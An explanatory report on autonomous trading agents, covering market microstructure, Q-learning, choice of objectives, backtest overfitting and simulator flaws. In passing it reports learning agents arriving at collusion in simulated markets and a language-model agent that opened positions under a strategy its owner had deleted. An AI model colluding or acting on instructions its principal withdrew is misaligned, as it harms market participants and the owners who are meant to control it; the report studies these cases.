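# Autonomous trading agents: how their objectives are set, what they learn unasked, and how they are overseen

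## What is an automated trading agent, and how much does it decide?

An automated trading agent is a computer program that chooses and places trades, or divides money among investments, without a person approving each decision. Its owner supplies an objective, such as profit, along with an account, market data and perhaps some limits. Programs have traded on exchanges for decades, mostly by following instructions people wrote in advance. Two newer kinds work out at least part of the strategy themselves. One learns it by trial and error. The other is a general-purpose language model, the technology behind chatbots, which reads a goal in ordinary English and replies with a trade order.

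When the software picks the method, its owner may not know beforehand which one it will pick. In simulated markets, learning agents have arrived at strategies nobody asked for, including collusion. There is much less evidence from real markets. The finance economist Goldstein points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms.

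### One order through an electronic market

An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each asset, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order sets a price and waits in the book until someone takes it. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once at the best prices available. Most books use price-time priority, which means that the best-priced orders trade first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Here is a small order book for an imaginary share.

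| Shares wanted | Price | Shares for sale |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $10.03 | 500 |
| | $10.02 | 300 |
| | $10.01 | 200 |
| 250 | $9.99 | |
| 400 | $9.98 | |

Suppose an agent sends a market order to buy 600 shares when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $10.00. It gets 200 shares at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and the last 100 at $10.03. It pays $6,011 in all, $11 more than the shares would have cost at the midpoint, and the cheapest share on sale now costs $10.03. The order has moved the price against the agent, which traders call price impact. Because of price impact, large investors split big orders into small ones, and an agent that trades in large amounts partly causes the prices it is trying to predict.

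Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, who quote a buying price and a selling price at the same time and earn the difference, called the spread. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), high-frequency trading firms, whose algorithms place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, had taken over this job on most venues by the late 2000s.

Some customers know more than the market maker does, which makes its job difficult. An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given its true future payoffs, which nobody observes directly. An informed trader knows something about that value that the price does not yet reflect. A noise trader's orders contain no such information. For example, someone might sell shares to pay for a house.

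Glosten and Milgrom's 1985 model derives the spread from this difference alone. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. One customer in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the true value is $110, the informed fifth and half of the others will want to buy, which is 60% of customers. If it is $90, only 40% will. A request to buy therefore raises the probability of the high value to 60%, and the expected value to $102. A market maker loses money on average if it sells for less than $102 or, by the same reasoning, buys for more than $98. That leaves a spread of $4, even for a market maker with no costs and no profit.

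Kyle's model, from the same year, describes how an informed trader hides among noise traders. The market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and moves the price in proportion to it, and moves it further when private information is large relative to the noise. An informed trader who buys aggressively therefore reveals that information and pays a higher price. Goldstein and two co-authors had learning agents decide how aggressively to trade on private information in their simulations.

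A market can produce sensible outcomes without intelligent participants. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, with the single restriction that they could not trade at a loss. They captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as human traders did, but not when the restriction was removed. Orderly trading is therefore weak evidence that the agents in a market are intelligent or understand what they are doing.

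### Who chooses the strategy

In the oldest kind of automation, people choose the strategy and the program carries it out. A typical algorithm of this kind splits a large order into pieces and times them, aiming to match the day's volume-weighted average price. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, describes a version in which machine learning forecasts prices and volumes, and ordinary code uses those forecasts to split and schedule the order according to a plan people wrote.

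A trading program can run unattended without choosing its own strategy. On public blockchains, for example, automated market makers quote cryptocurrency prices day and night without a dealer or human approval, but they use a fixed formula and have almost no discretion. Discussions of "autonomous trading" often confuse running unattended with choosing a strategy.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses its own actions from those its designer allows. The designer also specifies what the agent can observe and what numerical reward it receives after each action, such as the profit on the trade. The agent tries actions and repeats those that earned higher rewards. In a hypothetical case study from the FMSB, two dealers each use such an agent to make markets in corporate bonds. The agents adjust spreads, order sizes and quotes based on their own results, with limited human input and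 no rule written by either firm for when to widen the spread.

The owner of a language-model agent states its goal in words. The survey *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. The agent takes in prices, news and sometimes charts, retrieves notes on earlier decisions, reasons in text about what to do, and sends an order, whose result is added to its memory. Its strategy draws on the owner's instruction, those notes and what the underlying model learned in training, most of which had nothing to do with trading. Some developers train the language model further on trading rewards, so these agents overlap with reinforcement-learning agents. Of the 185 studies in the survey, 80 tested systems whose output was an actual trade or allocation, in a backtest (a trial on past data), a simulation, a benchmark or live trading.

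How much a language-model agent decides depends heavily on the instruction it receives. Two of the sample instructions in *Agentic Trading overview*, a guide from the American retail broker Robinhood, show the range. One is to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one stock and 80% in another. If the account holds $3,000 of the first and $7,000 of the second, the agent sells $1,000 of the first and buys $1,000 of the second, which a spreadsheet could calculate. The other is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. For this, the agent has to decide which companies qualify, how many to hold and how much to invest in each.

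Portfolio allocation belongs with trading because its output, a set of weights, is turned into orders, and a learning system can set those weights as freely as it sets quotes. Automated advice, or robo-advice, usually decides much less. A customer answers questions about age, goals and tolerance for losses, and the service assigns a standard mix of funds and rebalances it on a schedule. A service that only makes recommendations and leaves the customer to place the orders is not a trading agent in the sense used here.

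### How Q-learning arrives at a strategy

Much of the research on learning traders uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, write the problem that each of their agents has to solve as:

V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ E[V(s′) | s, x] }

Here s is the situation, x the action, u the profit from that action, and s′ the situation that follows. E is the average over possible outcomes, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later profit count for less than present profit. The value of a situation is therefore the best available sum of present profit and discounted future value. A trader who knew all the probabilities could calculate this value, but a learning agent doesn't know them and has to estimate it from experience.

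It does so with a table that holds one entry, called a Q-value, for every pair of situation and action. Each entry is the agent's current estimate of what that action will eventually pay in that situation. The agent looks up its situation, takes an action, observes the profit and the new situation, and then corrects the one entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + ρ × best entry in the new situation)

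The weight α, or learning rate, sets how much the latest experience counts against everything before it.

Suppose the price is well below an agent's estimate of fundamental value, and the agent can buy 100 shares or 500. In its table, the entry for the small order is $40 and the entry for the large one is $50. The agent picks the large order, pushes the price up and loses $10. The price is now close to its estimate, and the best entry for that situation is $30. With ρ = 0.9, the experience is worth −10 + 0.9 × 30 = $17. With α = 0.1, the entry for the large order becomes (1 − 0.1) × 50 + 0.1 × 17 = $46.70.

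That is still above $40, so the agent will buy 500 again next time. If the same loss keeps recurring, the entry falls to $43.73, then $41.06, then $38.65, and after the fourth loss the agent switches to small orders. With α at 0.5, the first loss would have cut the entry to $33.50 and triggered the switch immediately. A higher α makes an agent adapt faster but also makes it more easily misled by chance.

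In some models, the update ignores future profits. Colliard et al. (2025) study algorithmic market makers that quote prices to a client, and each update is a weighted average of only the old entry and the profit just realised. Under that rule, the $10 loss would lower the $50 entry to $44.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never learn what the others earn. The agent therefore sometimes picks an action at random, and does so less often as its estimates improve. A common schedule sets the chance of a random action in round t at e^(−βt). If β is 0.00001, the agent still acts at random about 37% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and less than 1% after 500,000.

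As the agent experiments less, it has fewer chances to correct a mistaken entry, because an entry changes only when the agent takes the action it describes. Once the entry for the large order stands at $38.65 and experimenting has almost stopped, the agent will keep trading small even if the four losses were bad luck. Goldstein attributes some of the collusion in the simulations to this kind of learning bias.

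Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to find the best strategy if, among other conditions, the odds in its environment stay fixed and it never stops trying every action. A market full of other learning agents breaks the first condition, because rivals are part of each agent's environment and their behaviour keeps changing. The second condition fails when an agent's exploration fades out. Economists therefore cannot work out on paper how such a group will end up behaving, so they run simulations. Commercial systems usually face too many situations for a table, so they use a neural network to estimate the entries, which makes the result even harder to predict or interpret.

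### What is in use in late 2026

Professional firms report very little trading by agents that choose their own strategy. In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden took the first point from the FMSB's February review, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The FMSB found AI mostly in small modules of larger systems, estimating liquidity or suggesting where to send an order, with human supervision and separate limits on what could reach the market. Its understanding was that generative AI, which includes language models, was not trading directly. The FMSB based these findings on conversations with its members, who know their systems well but also have an interest in showing that existing controls suffice.

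*AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reports a survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which 728 firms described 836 uses of AI. Nearly half of these uses were still in development or experimentation. Nineteen concerned portfolio optimisation, ten algorithmic trading, three high-frequency trading and two automated advice, which together make up 4% of the total. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop.

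The sample was poorly suited to finding trading agents, though. About 63% of respondents had fewer than 50 staff, and 319 of the 728 came from Portugal or Malta. Eight came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest high-frequency firms have their headquarters. The survey is good evidence that ordinary European investment firms were not handing trading over to AI in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the specialists most likely to do so.

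More recent statements point the same way. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, treated the large-scale use of AI trading agents as something supervisors still had time to prepare for. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their work for a while because agents might go rogue and clients value human relationships. Those reasons are reasonable, though the traders have a personal stake in the question.

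Retail investors have moved faster. In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agents, each trading from a separate account that the customer funds. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). The company then began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. eToro, Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

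Roberts adds that agents were transacting on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. That averages about 200 a day for each of 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably includes data requests as well as trades.

The headline numbers may overstate how many of these agents trade unattended. Robinhood described "Loops" that would let an agent trade overnight while its owner slept, but in late October its product page for the ready-made agents, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed them as coming soon. According to the same page, trade approvals are on by default, and an agent that waits for approval of every order is closer to an adviser. Customers can let an agent trade without asking, though Robinhood warns that such trading may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Neither the company's pages nor Roberts's article gives the number of customers who have chosen this.

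## What should a trading agent be told to maximise?

An agent's objective is the quantity its owner tells it to maximise, either through a reward formula or in a few sentences of English. "Make money" is too vague for either, because the strategy with the highest average profit can ruin most of the accounts that follow it, and some standard objectives favour such a strategy and others don't.

Two imaginary strategies show the disagreement. Strategy A gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 30% in the other 2%, which is roughly how selling insurance against market crashes pays off. Strategy B either gains 2.3% or loses 1.7% each month, with equal probability. The figures exclude financing costs, and the risk-free rate is assumed to be zero.

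| Monthly score | Strategy A | Strategy B | Better |
|:---|---:|---:|:---:|
| Expected profit | 0.38% | 0.30% | A |
| Mean-variance utility (λ = 1) | 0.19% | 0.26% | B |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.09 | 0.15 | B |
| Expected log growth | 0.26% | 0.28% | B |

### Profit, growth and variance

Expected profit is the average of the possible profits, weighted by their probabilities. For A it is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 30% = 0.38%. Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, an early paper on training agents directly on financial objectives, write out the profit of a trader who always deals in the same number of shares. Leaving out interest on cash, it is:

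profit = μ × Σ [ F(t−1) × r(t) − δ × |F(t) − F(t−1)| ]

Here μ is the number of shares and r(t) is the change in price. The position F is 1 if the trader owns the shares, 0 if it has none, and −1 if it has sold borrowed shares and so gains when the price falls. The last term subtracts a cost δ per share whenever the position changes. Without it, an agent would learn to trade on price moves smaller than the cost of trading.

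Expected profit ignores risk, so a certain gain of $100 scores the same as a coin toss between gaining $10,100 and losing $9,900. Maximising it also means borrowing without limit, as long as the strategy makes money on average. If the owner borrows $2 for every $1 of their own (threefold leverage), A gains 3% in a normal month and loses 90% in a bad one, and its expected profit triples to 1.14% a month.

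Most of those accounts would do very badly, because returns compound. A trader who reinvests everything multiplies its wealth by (1 + R) each month, where R is the month's return. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the long-run growth rate is:

g = E[ ln(1 + R) ]

For A without leverage, this is 0.98 × ln 1.01 + 0.02 × ln 0.70, or 0.26% a month. At threefold leverage it is 0.98 × ln 1.03 + 0.02 × ln 0.10, or about −1.7% a month. Over ten years, leveraged accounts would end with nearly four times their starting money on average, but the median account, which goes through two crashes, would lose about two-thirds. The average is pulled up by the 9% of accounts that avoid a crash and grow about 35-fold.

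Maximising expected log growth, also known as the Kelly criterion, gives every strategy a best size. For strategy A, growth peaks at about 1.3 times leverage and turns negative a little above 2 times. For strategy B, it peaks at 7.7 times, where a bad month loses 13% of the account, which many people would find intolerable. Log growth suits an owner who reinvests everything and can wait, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a client will panic and withdraw after three bad months.

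Mean-variance utility lets the owner state an aversion to risk directly:

U = E[R] − λ × Var[R]

The larger λ is, the more expected return the owner will give up to reduce variance. B scores higher than A for any λ above about 0.54. With λ = 0.5, the formula approximates log growth when returns are small, but a 30% loss is too large for the approximation to be accurate. At that setting, A scores slightly higher than B, although A's true growth rate is lower.

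Variance also counts both unexpected gains and unexpected losses as risk. A strategy that loses 0.24% in 98% of months and gains 30.76% in the rest would have exactly the same mean and variance as A, and so the same mean-variance utility and Sharpe ratio, even though it would never lose more than 0.24% in a month.

### The Sharpe ratio as a reward

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. Leverage multiplies both quantities by the same factor, so A's ratio is 0.09 with or without it. An agent trained on the Sharpe ratio therefore learns what to hold but not how much to borrow, which somebody else has to decide.

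Investors usually quote the ratio per year. Multiplying the monthly figure by √12 gives 0.30 for A and 0.52 for B, but this assumes that one month's return is unrelated to the next. If losses come in runs, a year is riskier than the monthly figures suggest. *MOIRA* (2026), a paper on language-model traders, states its conversion rule for this reason.

A learning agent needs a reward after every step, and a single return has no standard deviation. Moody and Saffell's solution is the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return raises or lowers the ratio so far. The agent keeps a running average m of its returns and a running average q of its squared returns. Each new return R moves both by a small fraction of the gap between the new value and the old average. The reward is then:

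D = [ q(R − m) − ½m(R² − q) ] / (q − m²)^(3/2)

Suppose an agent has followed B for a long time, so that m = 0.003 and q = 0.000409. A 2.3% gain earns a reward of 1.0, a 1.7% loss earns −1.0, and a 30% loss earns −32. But a 30% gain earns −1.6, which is worse than the reward for an ordinary losing month, because the gain adds more to the measured risk than to the average return. The reward peaks at a gain of 13.6%, which is q divided by m, and then falls. *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) lists this penalty on large gains as a defect of the Sharpe ratio itself.

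Moody and Saffell tested their approach on US data from 1970 to 1994. Each month the agents chose between the S&P 500 share index and short-term government debt, and could also bet against the index. Trades cost 0.5%, and the agents retrained every year on the previous 20 years. The annual Sharpe ratio was 0.83 for a group of agents trained on the step-by-step reward, 0.63 for a Q-learning group and 0.34 for holding the index. The two groups used different neural networks, and the Q-learners traded much more often, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the objective.

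Moody's other work provides somewhat more direct evidence. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021), Moody and co-authors found that training on the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than training on profit. This step-by-step version of the Sharpe ratio is still an approximation. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a way to train on the exact ratio. This did significantly better in the training years, but overfitting to them limited its value afterwards.

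### Limits on large losses

An owner can also keep expected profit as the objective but limit how much the agent may lose in a bad month. One common limit is on value-at-risk, which at the 95% level is the loss that a strategy exceeds in no more than 5% of months.

Strategy A passes this test easily. Its crashes come in only 2% of months, so at the 95% level its value-at-risk shows no loss, compared with 1.7% for B. At the 99% level, A's value-at-risk is 30%. An agent that maximises profit under a 95% limit will therefore tend towards strategies that lose rarely but heavily.

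Expected shortfall, the average result in the worst 5% of months, avoids that blind spot. It is a loss of 11.4% for A and 1.7% for B. Calculating it still requires knowing how often crashes happen. A two-year record of A has a 62% chance of containing no crashes, and an agent trained on such a crash-free record would have no reason to avoid A.

### Selling a large order and making a market

Some agents have no say in what to buy or sell. A fund decides to sell 10,000 shares, say, and the agent chooses only the timing. Selling fast pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to whatever the price does in the meantime. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turn this into one quantity to minimise:

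E[cost] + λ × Var[cost]

The cost is the value of the shares at the starting price minus the money the fund receives. Suppose the agent sells n(k) shares in hour k and has x(k) left afterwards. If its trades have no lasting effect on the price, then:

E[cost] = Σ n(k) × h(n(k))

Var[cost] = σ² × Σ x(k)²

h is the fall in the price per share caused by selling that many shares in an hour, and σ is the standard deviation of the hourly price change. Suppose every 1,000 shares sold in an hour lower that hour's price by one cent, and σ is 20 cents. In the model, the first hour's starting price is known, so selling everything in that hour carries no risk.

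| Shares sold in each hour | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|:---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 5,000, then 3,000, 1,500 and 500 | $365 | $1,082 |
| 2,500 in each of four hours | $250 | $1,871 |

With λ = 0, the even schedule is best. Of the three schedules, the front-loaded one is best at λ = 0.0001, and selling everything in the first hour is best at λ = 0.001. Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that the choice of λ is partly subjective. They also show that deviating slightly from the cheapest schedule reduces risk a lot for little money. In this example, an extra $115 of expected cost cuts the standard deviation by 42%. In the published version of the paper, they also consider value-at-risk in place of variance.

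A market maker has a related problem. Its customers' buying and selling rarely balance, and it can lose more on the leftover shares than it earned in spreads. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, have the market maker maximise:

E[ −exp(−γ × (X + qS)) ]

X is its cash at the end of the session, q the number of shares it then holds (negative if it owes shares), S the price and γ its aversion to risk. The exponential makes each extra dollar of loss hurt more than the one before. When price changes follow a bell curve, maximising this is the same as maximising expected wealth minus γ/2 times its variance. A learning agent can approximate it with a simpler reward for each period:

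reward = spread income + change in the value of inventory − φ × q²

The last term penalises an inventory of 100 shares four times as heavily as one of 50, whether the agent owns the shares or owes them, and φ sets the size of the penalty.

In the original model, the market maker sets its quotes around an adjusted price, S − qγσ²(T − t), where T − t is the time left and σ is now the volatility over one full session. Suppose it holds 50 shares priced at $100, σ is $2 and γ is 0.001. At the start of the session, the adjusted price is $99.80. The market maker therefore lowers both quotes, which makes customers more likely to buy from it and less likely to sell to it. The model assumes that incoming orders carry no information about value, so it leaves out the main danger in Glosten and Milgrom's account of the spread, which is trading with someone who knows more.

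### Over what period, and for whom

In that example, the adjustment shrinks to ten cents halfway through the session and to nothing at the close. The model values leftover shares at the closing price, so an agent following it has no reason to avoid holding them overnight. To discourage this, the owner has to choose a later end date or add a separate penalty for shares held at the close.

Agents without a fixed end date usually rely on the discount factor, written ρ in the Q-learning formula, to set how far ahead they plan. A profit k steps away counts for ρ^k of its value, which gives a rough planning horizon of 1/(1 − ρ) steps. With ρ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, but the length of each step matters just as much. A profit one 390-minute trading day ahead counts for only 2% of its value if each step is a minute, while a profit a year ahead counts for about 8% if each step is a day.

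An agent with a short horizon ignores much of what its own trades do to later prices. It may buy heavily for an immediate profit, then lose money when it has to sell. Darmanin and Vella (2025), in *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, name short-sightedness as one reason firms have been slow to adopt reinforcement learning for trading. In their design, a language model writes a longer-term strategy and a reinforcement-learning agent makes the individual trades within it. This improved both returns and risk compared with the reinforcement-learning agent alone. A longer horizon also makes learning harder, because rewards arrive long after the trades that caused them.

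When an agent invests for a client, λ should come from the client. If the choice is between cash and one fund of shares, mean-variance utility gives a simple answer:

share in the fund = expected return above cash / (2 × λ × variance)

Suppose the fund is expected to return 5% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 18%. A client with λ = 1 should put 77% in the fund, and a client with λ = 3 should put in 26%. Clients don't know their λ. They say they are "moderate" or pick 3 on a scale of 5, and whoever converts that answer into a number decides most of the portfolio.

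In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) show how badly the conversion can go. They built and ran a platform on which users' language-model agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Most accounts traded pretend money at live prices. Users set their risk tolerance on a slider from 1 to 5, and each extra level raised the agent's leverage by about 0.4 times the account's own money.

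The leverage did not vary with the asset's risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed positions into six groups by the asset's recent volatility. The median leverage was five times in every group, though the most volatile assets were 5.7 times as volatile as the least. Under the formula above, with equal expected returns, positions in the most volatile group should have been about 32 times smaller than those in the least volatile. Forced closures, which happen when losses use up the money backing a position, rose from 0.7% of positions in the least volatile group to 4.3% in the most volatile. Overall, they made up 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses. Users probably thought that the leverage they chose would determine how much risk they took.

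### Objectives given in words

A language-model agent doesn't need a formula for its objective. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave each agent a role in plain English and put it in a simulated stock market. He told the value investor to buy undervalued assets and sell overvalued ones. He told the speculator, in a single sentence, to profit from market inefficiencies. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

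A typical market had eight agents and ran for 15 to 20 rounds. Each agent usually started with $1 million and 10,000 shares. Each round, a share paid either $0.40 or $2.40 with equal chance, $1.40 on average, and cash earned 5%, so the share's fundamental value was $1.40/0.05 = $28. In every round, the agents received a list of prices, recent trades and their own holdings, and replied with a valuation, a reason and their orders.

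The agents kept to their roles. In an earlier draft of the paper, Lopez-Lira reports that buying made up 91.4% of the decisions of agents with an optimistic role, 34.2% for contrarians and 2.1% for value investors. Prices in that test were often far above fundamental value, so the value investors were right to hold back, but the optimists kept buying because their prompt described assets as undervalued. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and did not pursue profit unless instructed to. The paper gives no figures for those losses.

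The prompts also affected prices. When the market opened at $14, the price rose towards $28. When it opened at $56, the price stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds. Two of the eight agents in each market were optimists, told that the higher payment had an 80–90% chance. Even if they were right, the share would be worth only $40 to $44. The sustained high price may not be typical, because a sample prompt in the same paper comes from a market that opened at $56 and was trading at $28 one round later.

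Taken literally, the instruction "maximise profit" means maximising expected profit, which favours Strategy A with as much leverage as the broker allows. The instruction doesn't give a deadline or a loss at which to stop. Nor does it specify whether unsold shares count at their latest price, or whether the agent may decide not to trade. A human trader would fill in most of this from professional training, an employment contract and the fear of being fired, whereas a language model relies on whatever it learned in training.

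Trading agents fill gaps in their objectives differently. *When Agents Trade* (2025) gave several agent designs the same live market information for two months, and their strategies diverged from the first day. One bet on falling prices throughout a mostly optimistic market, while another followed the trend. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents running on two small models, Gemini-2.5-lite and Claude-Haiku-4.5, took so little risk that they earned under 4% and their portfolios never fell more than 2.5% from a peak. Agents running on other models took far more risk in the same conditions. Changing an agent's underlying model may therefore change how much risk it takes, even if the prompt stays the same.

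*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) compared several wordings of the agent's objective in simulated trading. Each agent started with $100,000 and made 30 decisions over ten days, and software rejected any order that broke the trading rules or that the account could not cover. One prompt asked for risk-adjusted returns within the rules, and another said that maximum profit was the only goal. The average share of orders rejected rose from 6.9% under the first prompt to 14.1% under the second for GPT-6 Astra, from 7.2% to 13.6% for Claude Fable, and from 17.6% to 24.7% for Kimi K3.

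This is weaker evidence against asking for profit than it looks, because the profit prompt also told agents to push every boundary, and the price paths differed between prompts. Many agents also placed no orders under the first prompt, including in half of Astra's sessions, and Luo and colleagues count those sessions as having no rejections. Without those sessions, the rejection rates are roughly 14% under the first prompt and 19% under the profit prompt for Astra, 11% and 14% for Claude Fable, and 24% and 25% for Kimi. So nearly all of Kimi's increase, and about half of Claude Fable's, came from agents trading in more of the sessions.

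Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. On Barton and colleagues' platform, when users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely. In an earlier real-money trading contest by the same group, owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions were 4.2 times as likely as the typical owner to make a profit. Those owners may also have been better traders, so the difference may not be due to the wording alone.

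Owners can also give an agent conflicting instructions, since it may receive both a written strategy and a set of sliders. In the contest, the slider for trading frequency limited how fully an agent could carry out its written strategy. On the later platform, agents often followed the text instead and traded far more often than their owners had set. Barton and colleagues also describe an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had already deleted. It was still citing the deleted text three weeks later.

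## Why can an agent score well and still do the wrong thing?

An owner can choose a sensible objective and still end up with a bad agent, because nobody can measure an agent's future profit. The owner measures a proxy score instead, such as the Sharpe ratio on past data or the profit in a simulated market. Training and testing both favour whatever raises that score. Luck, gaps in the data and errors in the simulator can all raise it, often more easily than skill can.

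### Choosing the best of many backtests

If a firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies on five years of data, the best one can still score well by chance. Each strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which is 0.45 here, so each strategy has only about a 2% chance of scoring above 0.9. But the highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.26 standard errors above the mean. The best strategy should therefore score around 3.26 × 0.45, or nearly 1.5, compared with 0.83 for Moody and Saffell's best agents.

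A firm can run many trials without noticing. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. Picking the combination with the best average means choosing among 12 candidates, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It compares the winner's score with the score that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach, instead of with zero:

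SR₀ = √V × [ (1 − c) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)) ]

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + ¼ × (kurt − 1) × SR²) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and V is the variance of the Sharpe estimates. The constant c is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Skew is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurt (kurtosis) is high when extreme gains or losses are common. Negative skew and high kurtosis both make the estimate less certain.

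The best of the 1,000 worthless strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, and an ordinary test gives more than 99.9% confidence that it has skill. The deflated Sharpe ratio gives only about 54%. To reach 95% with five years of daily returns that follow a bell curve, the strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2. The required ratio is much higher for short records. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, which put SR₀ at 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, far above the Sharpe ratio of any of its strategies.

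The weak point of the correction is N, the number of independent trials. A hundred versions of one prompt are not a hundred independent trials, so counting them all sets the bar too high. *VST* (2026), which reports on the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, acknowledges this problem with its own benchmark. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates the effective number of independent trials. The more common mistake is to make no correction. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on language-model trading and found none that had applied one. In one of those papers, the developers of an agent called FinMem chose its attitude to risk by checking which setting earned the most during the test itself.

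When an agent is overfitted in this way, its score collapses on data that wasn't used to select it. That data can serve as a test only once, because a developer who adjusts the agent and tries the same data again has made the data part of the selection.

### Losses missing from the data

Strategy A loses 30% in 2% of months and gains 1% in the rest, so about 62% (0.98²⁴) of its 24-month backtests contain no losses. Those backtests show a total return of 27%, and their Sharpe ratio is infinite because the returns never vary. Over the long run, the strategy grows by only about 6% every two years.

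Choosing among backtests makes this worse. If a firm backtests ten strategies like A, with crashes in different months, about six will look flawless and rank above every strategy whose record reflects its true risk. The deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't identify them. It would widen the margin of error by about 30% if the firm knew A's true skew and kurtosis, but the firm has to estimate both from the same crash-free record. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one crash, it would need 149 months of data.

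| Length of record | Standard error of annual Sharpe ratio | Expected best of 1,000 worthless strategies | Chance that A shows no crash |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 trading days | 2.2 | 7.3 | 95% |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 3.3 | 78% |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 5 years | 0.45 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 20 years | 0.22 | 0.7 | 1% |

Similarly, on Barton and colleagues' platform, the 3.2% of positions that ended in forced closure caused most of the losses. Agents that followed price momentum at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the forced closures. If forced closures had been spread randomly across positions, an owner would have had a 52% chance of watching 20 positions without seeing one. Because they were concentrated in one group of agents, most other owners could have watched for much longer without seeing one.

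An agent can look skilled because of which companies a test includes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested agents on 56 American companies that are large today. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, because the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk or failed. Wang reports this and compares the agents with random choices from the same list. If the agents were compared only with the index, returns that came from the list would be mistaken for skill.

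A long run of small, steady gains is the usual warning sign that an agent may lose heavily in a crash, especially when it uses a lot of leverage. An owner can also test for this by adding an invented crash to the data and measuring how much the agent loses.

### Simulators that fill every order

Most backtests replay old prices as if the agent's own orders had no effect on them. In the case of the imaginary share with a midpoint price of $10.00, buying 600 shares cost $11 more than it would have at the midpoint. If the midpoint then rises by a cent, a simulator that fills orders at the midpoint records a profit of $6, while a real account would be down $5. The simulated profit also doubles whenever the order doubles, so the agent learns to trade as much as it can, although the real cost per share rises with the size of the order.

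An agent trained to sell 10,000 shares would learn the wrong schedule if its training left out price impact. In the Almgren and Chriss example, price impact was the only reason to spread the sale over several hours. Without it, selling everything at once costs nothing and carries no risk, so it is the best schedule for any owner who dislikes risk at all.

Simulators can approximate impact. Wang adds a cost equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume, so an order for 1% of the volume in a stock with 2% volatility costs 0.2% more. But many studies leave out even simpler costs. Xia and colleagues found a description of how transaction costs were handled for only 47 of the 80 trading systems they surveyed. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents, a well-known system of cooperating language models, in which the Sharpe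 ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after.

Barton and colleagues' pretend-money accounts had three such flaws. The accounts filled every order at the latest price, whatever its size, left out the regular funding charges on perpetual futures, and closed losing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. With real money, forced closures would have come sooner and done more damage.

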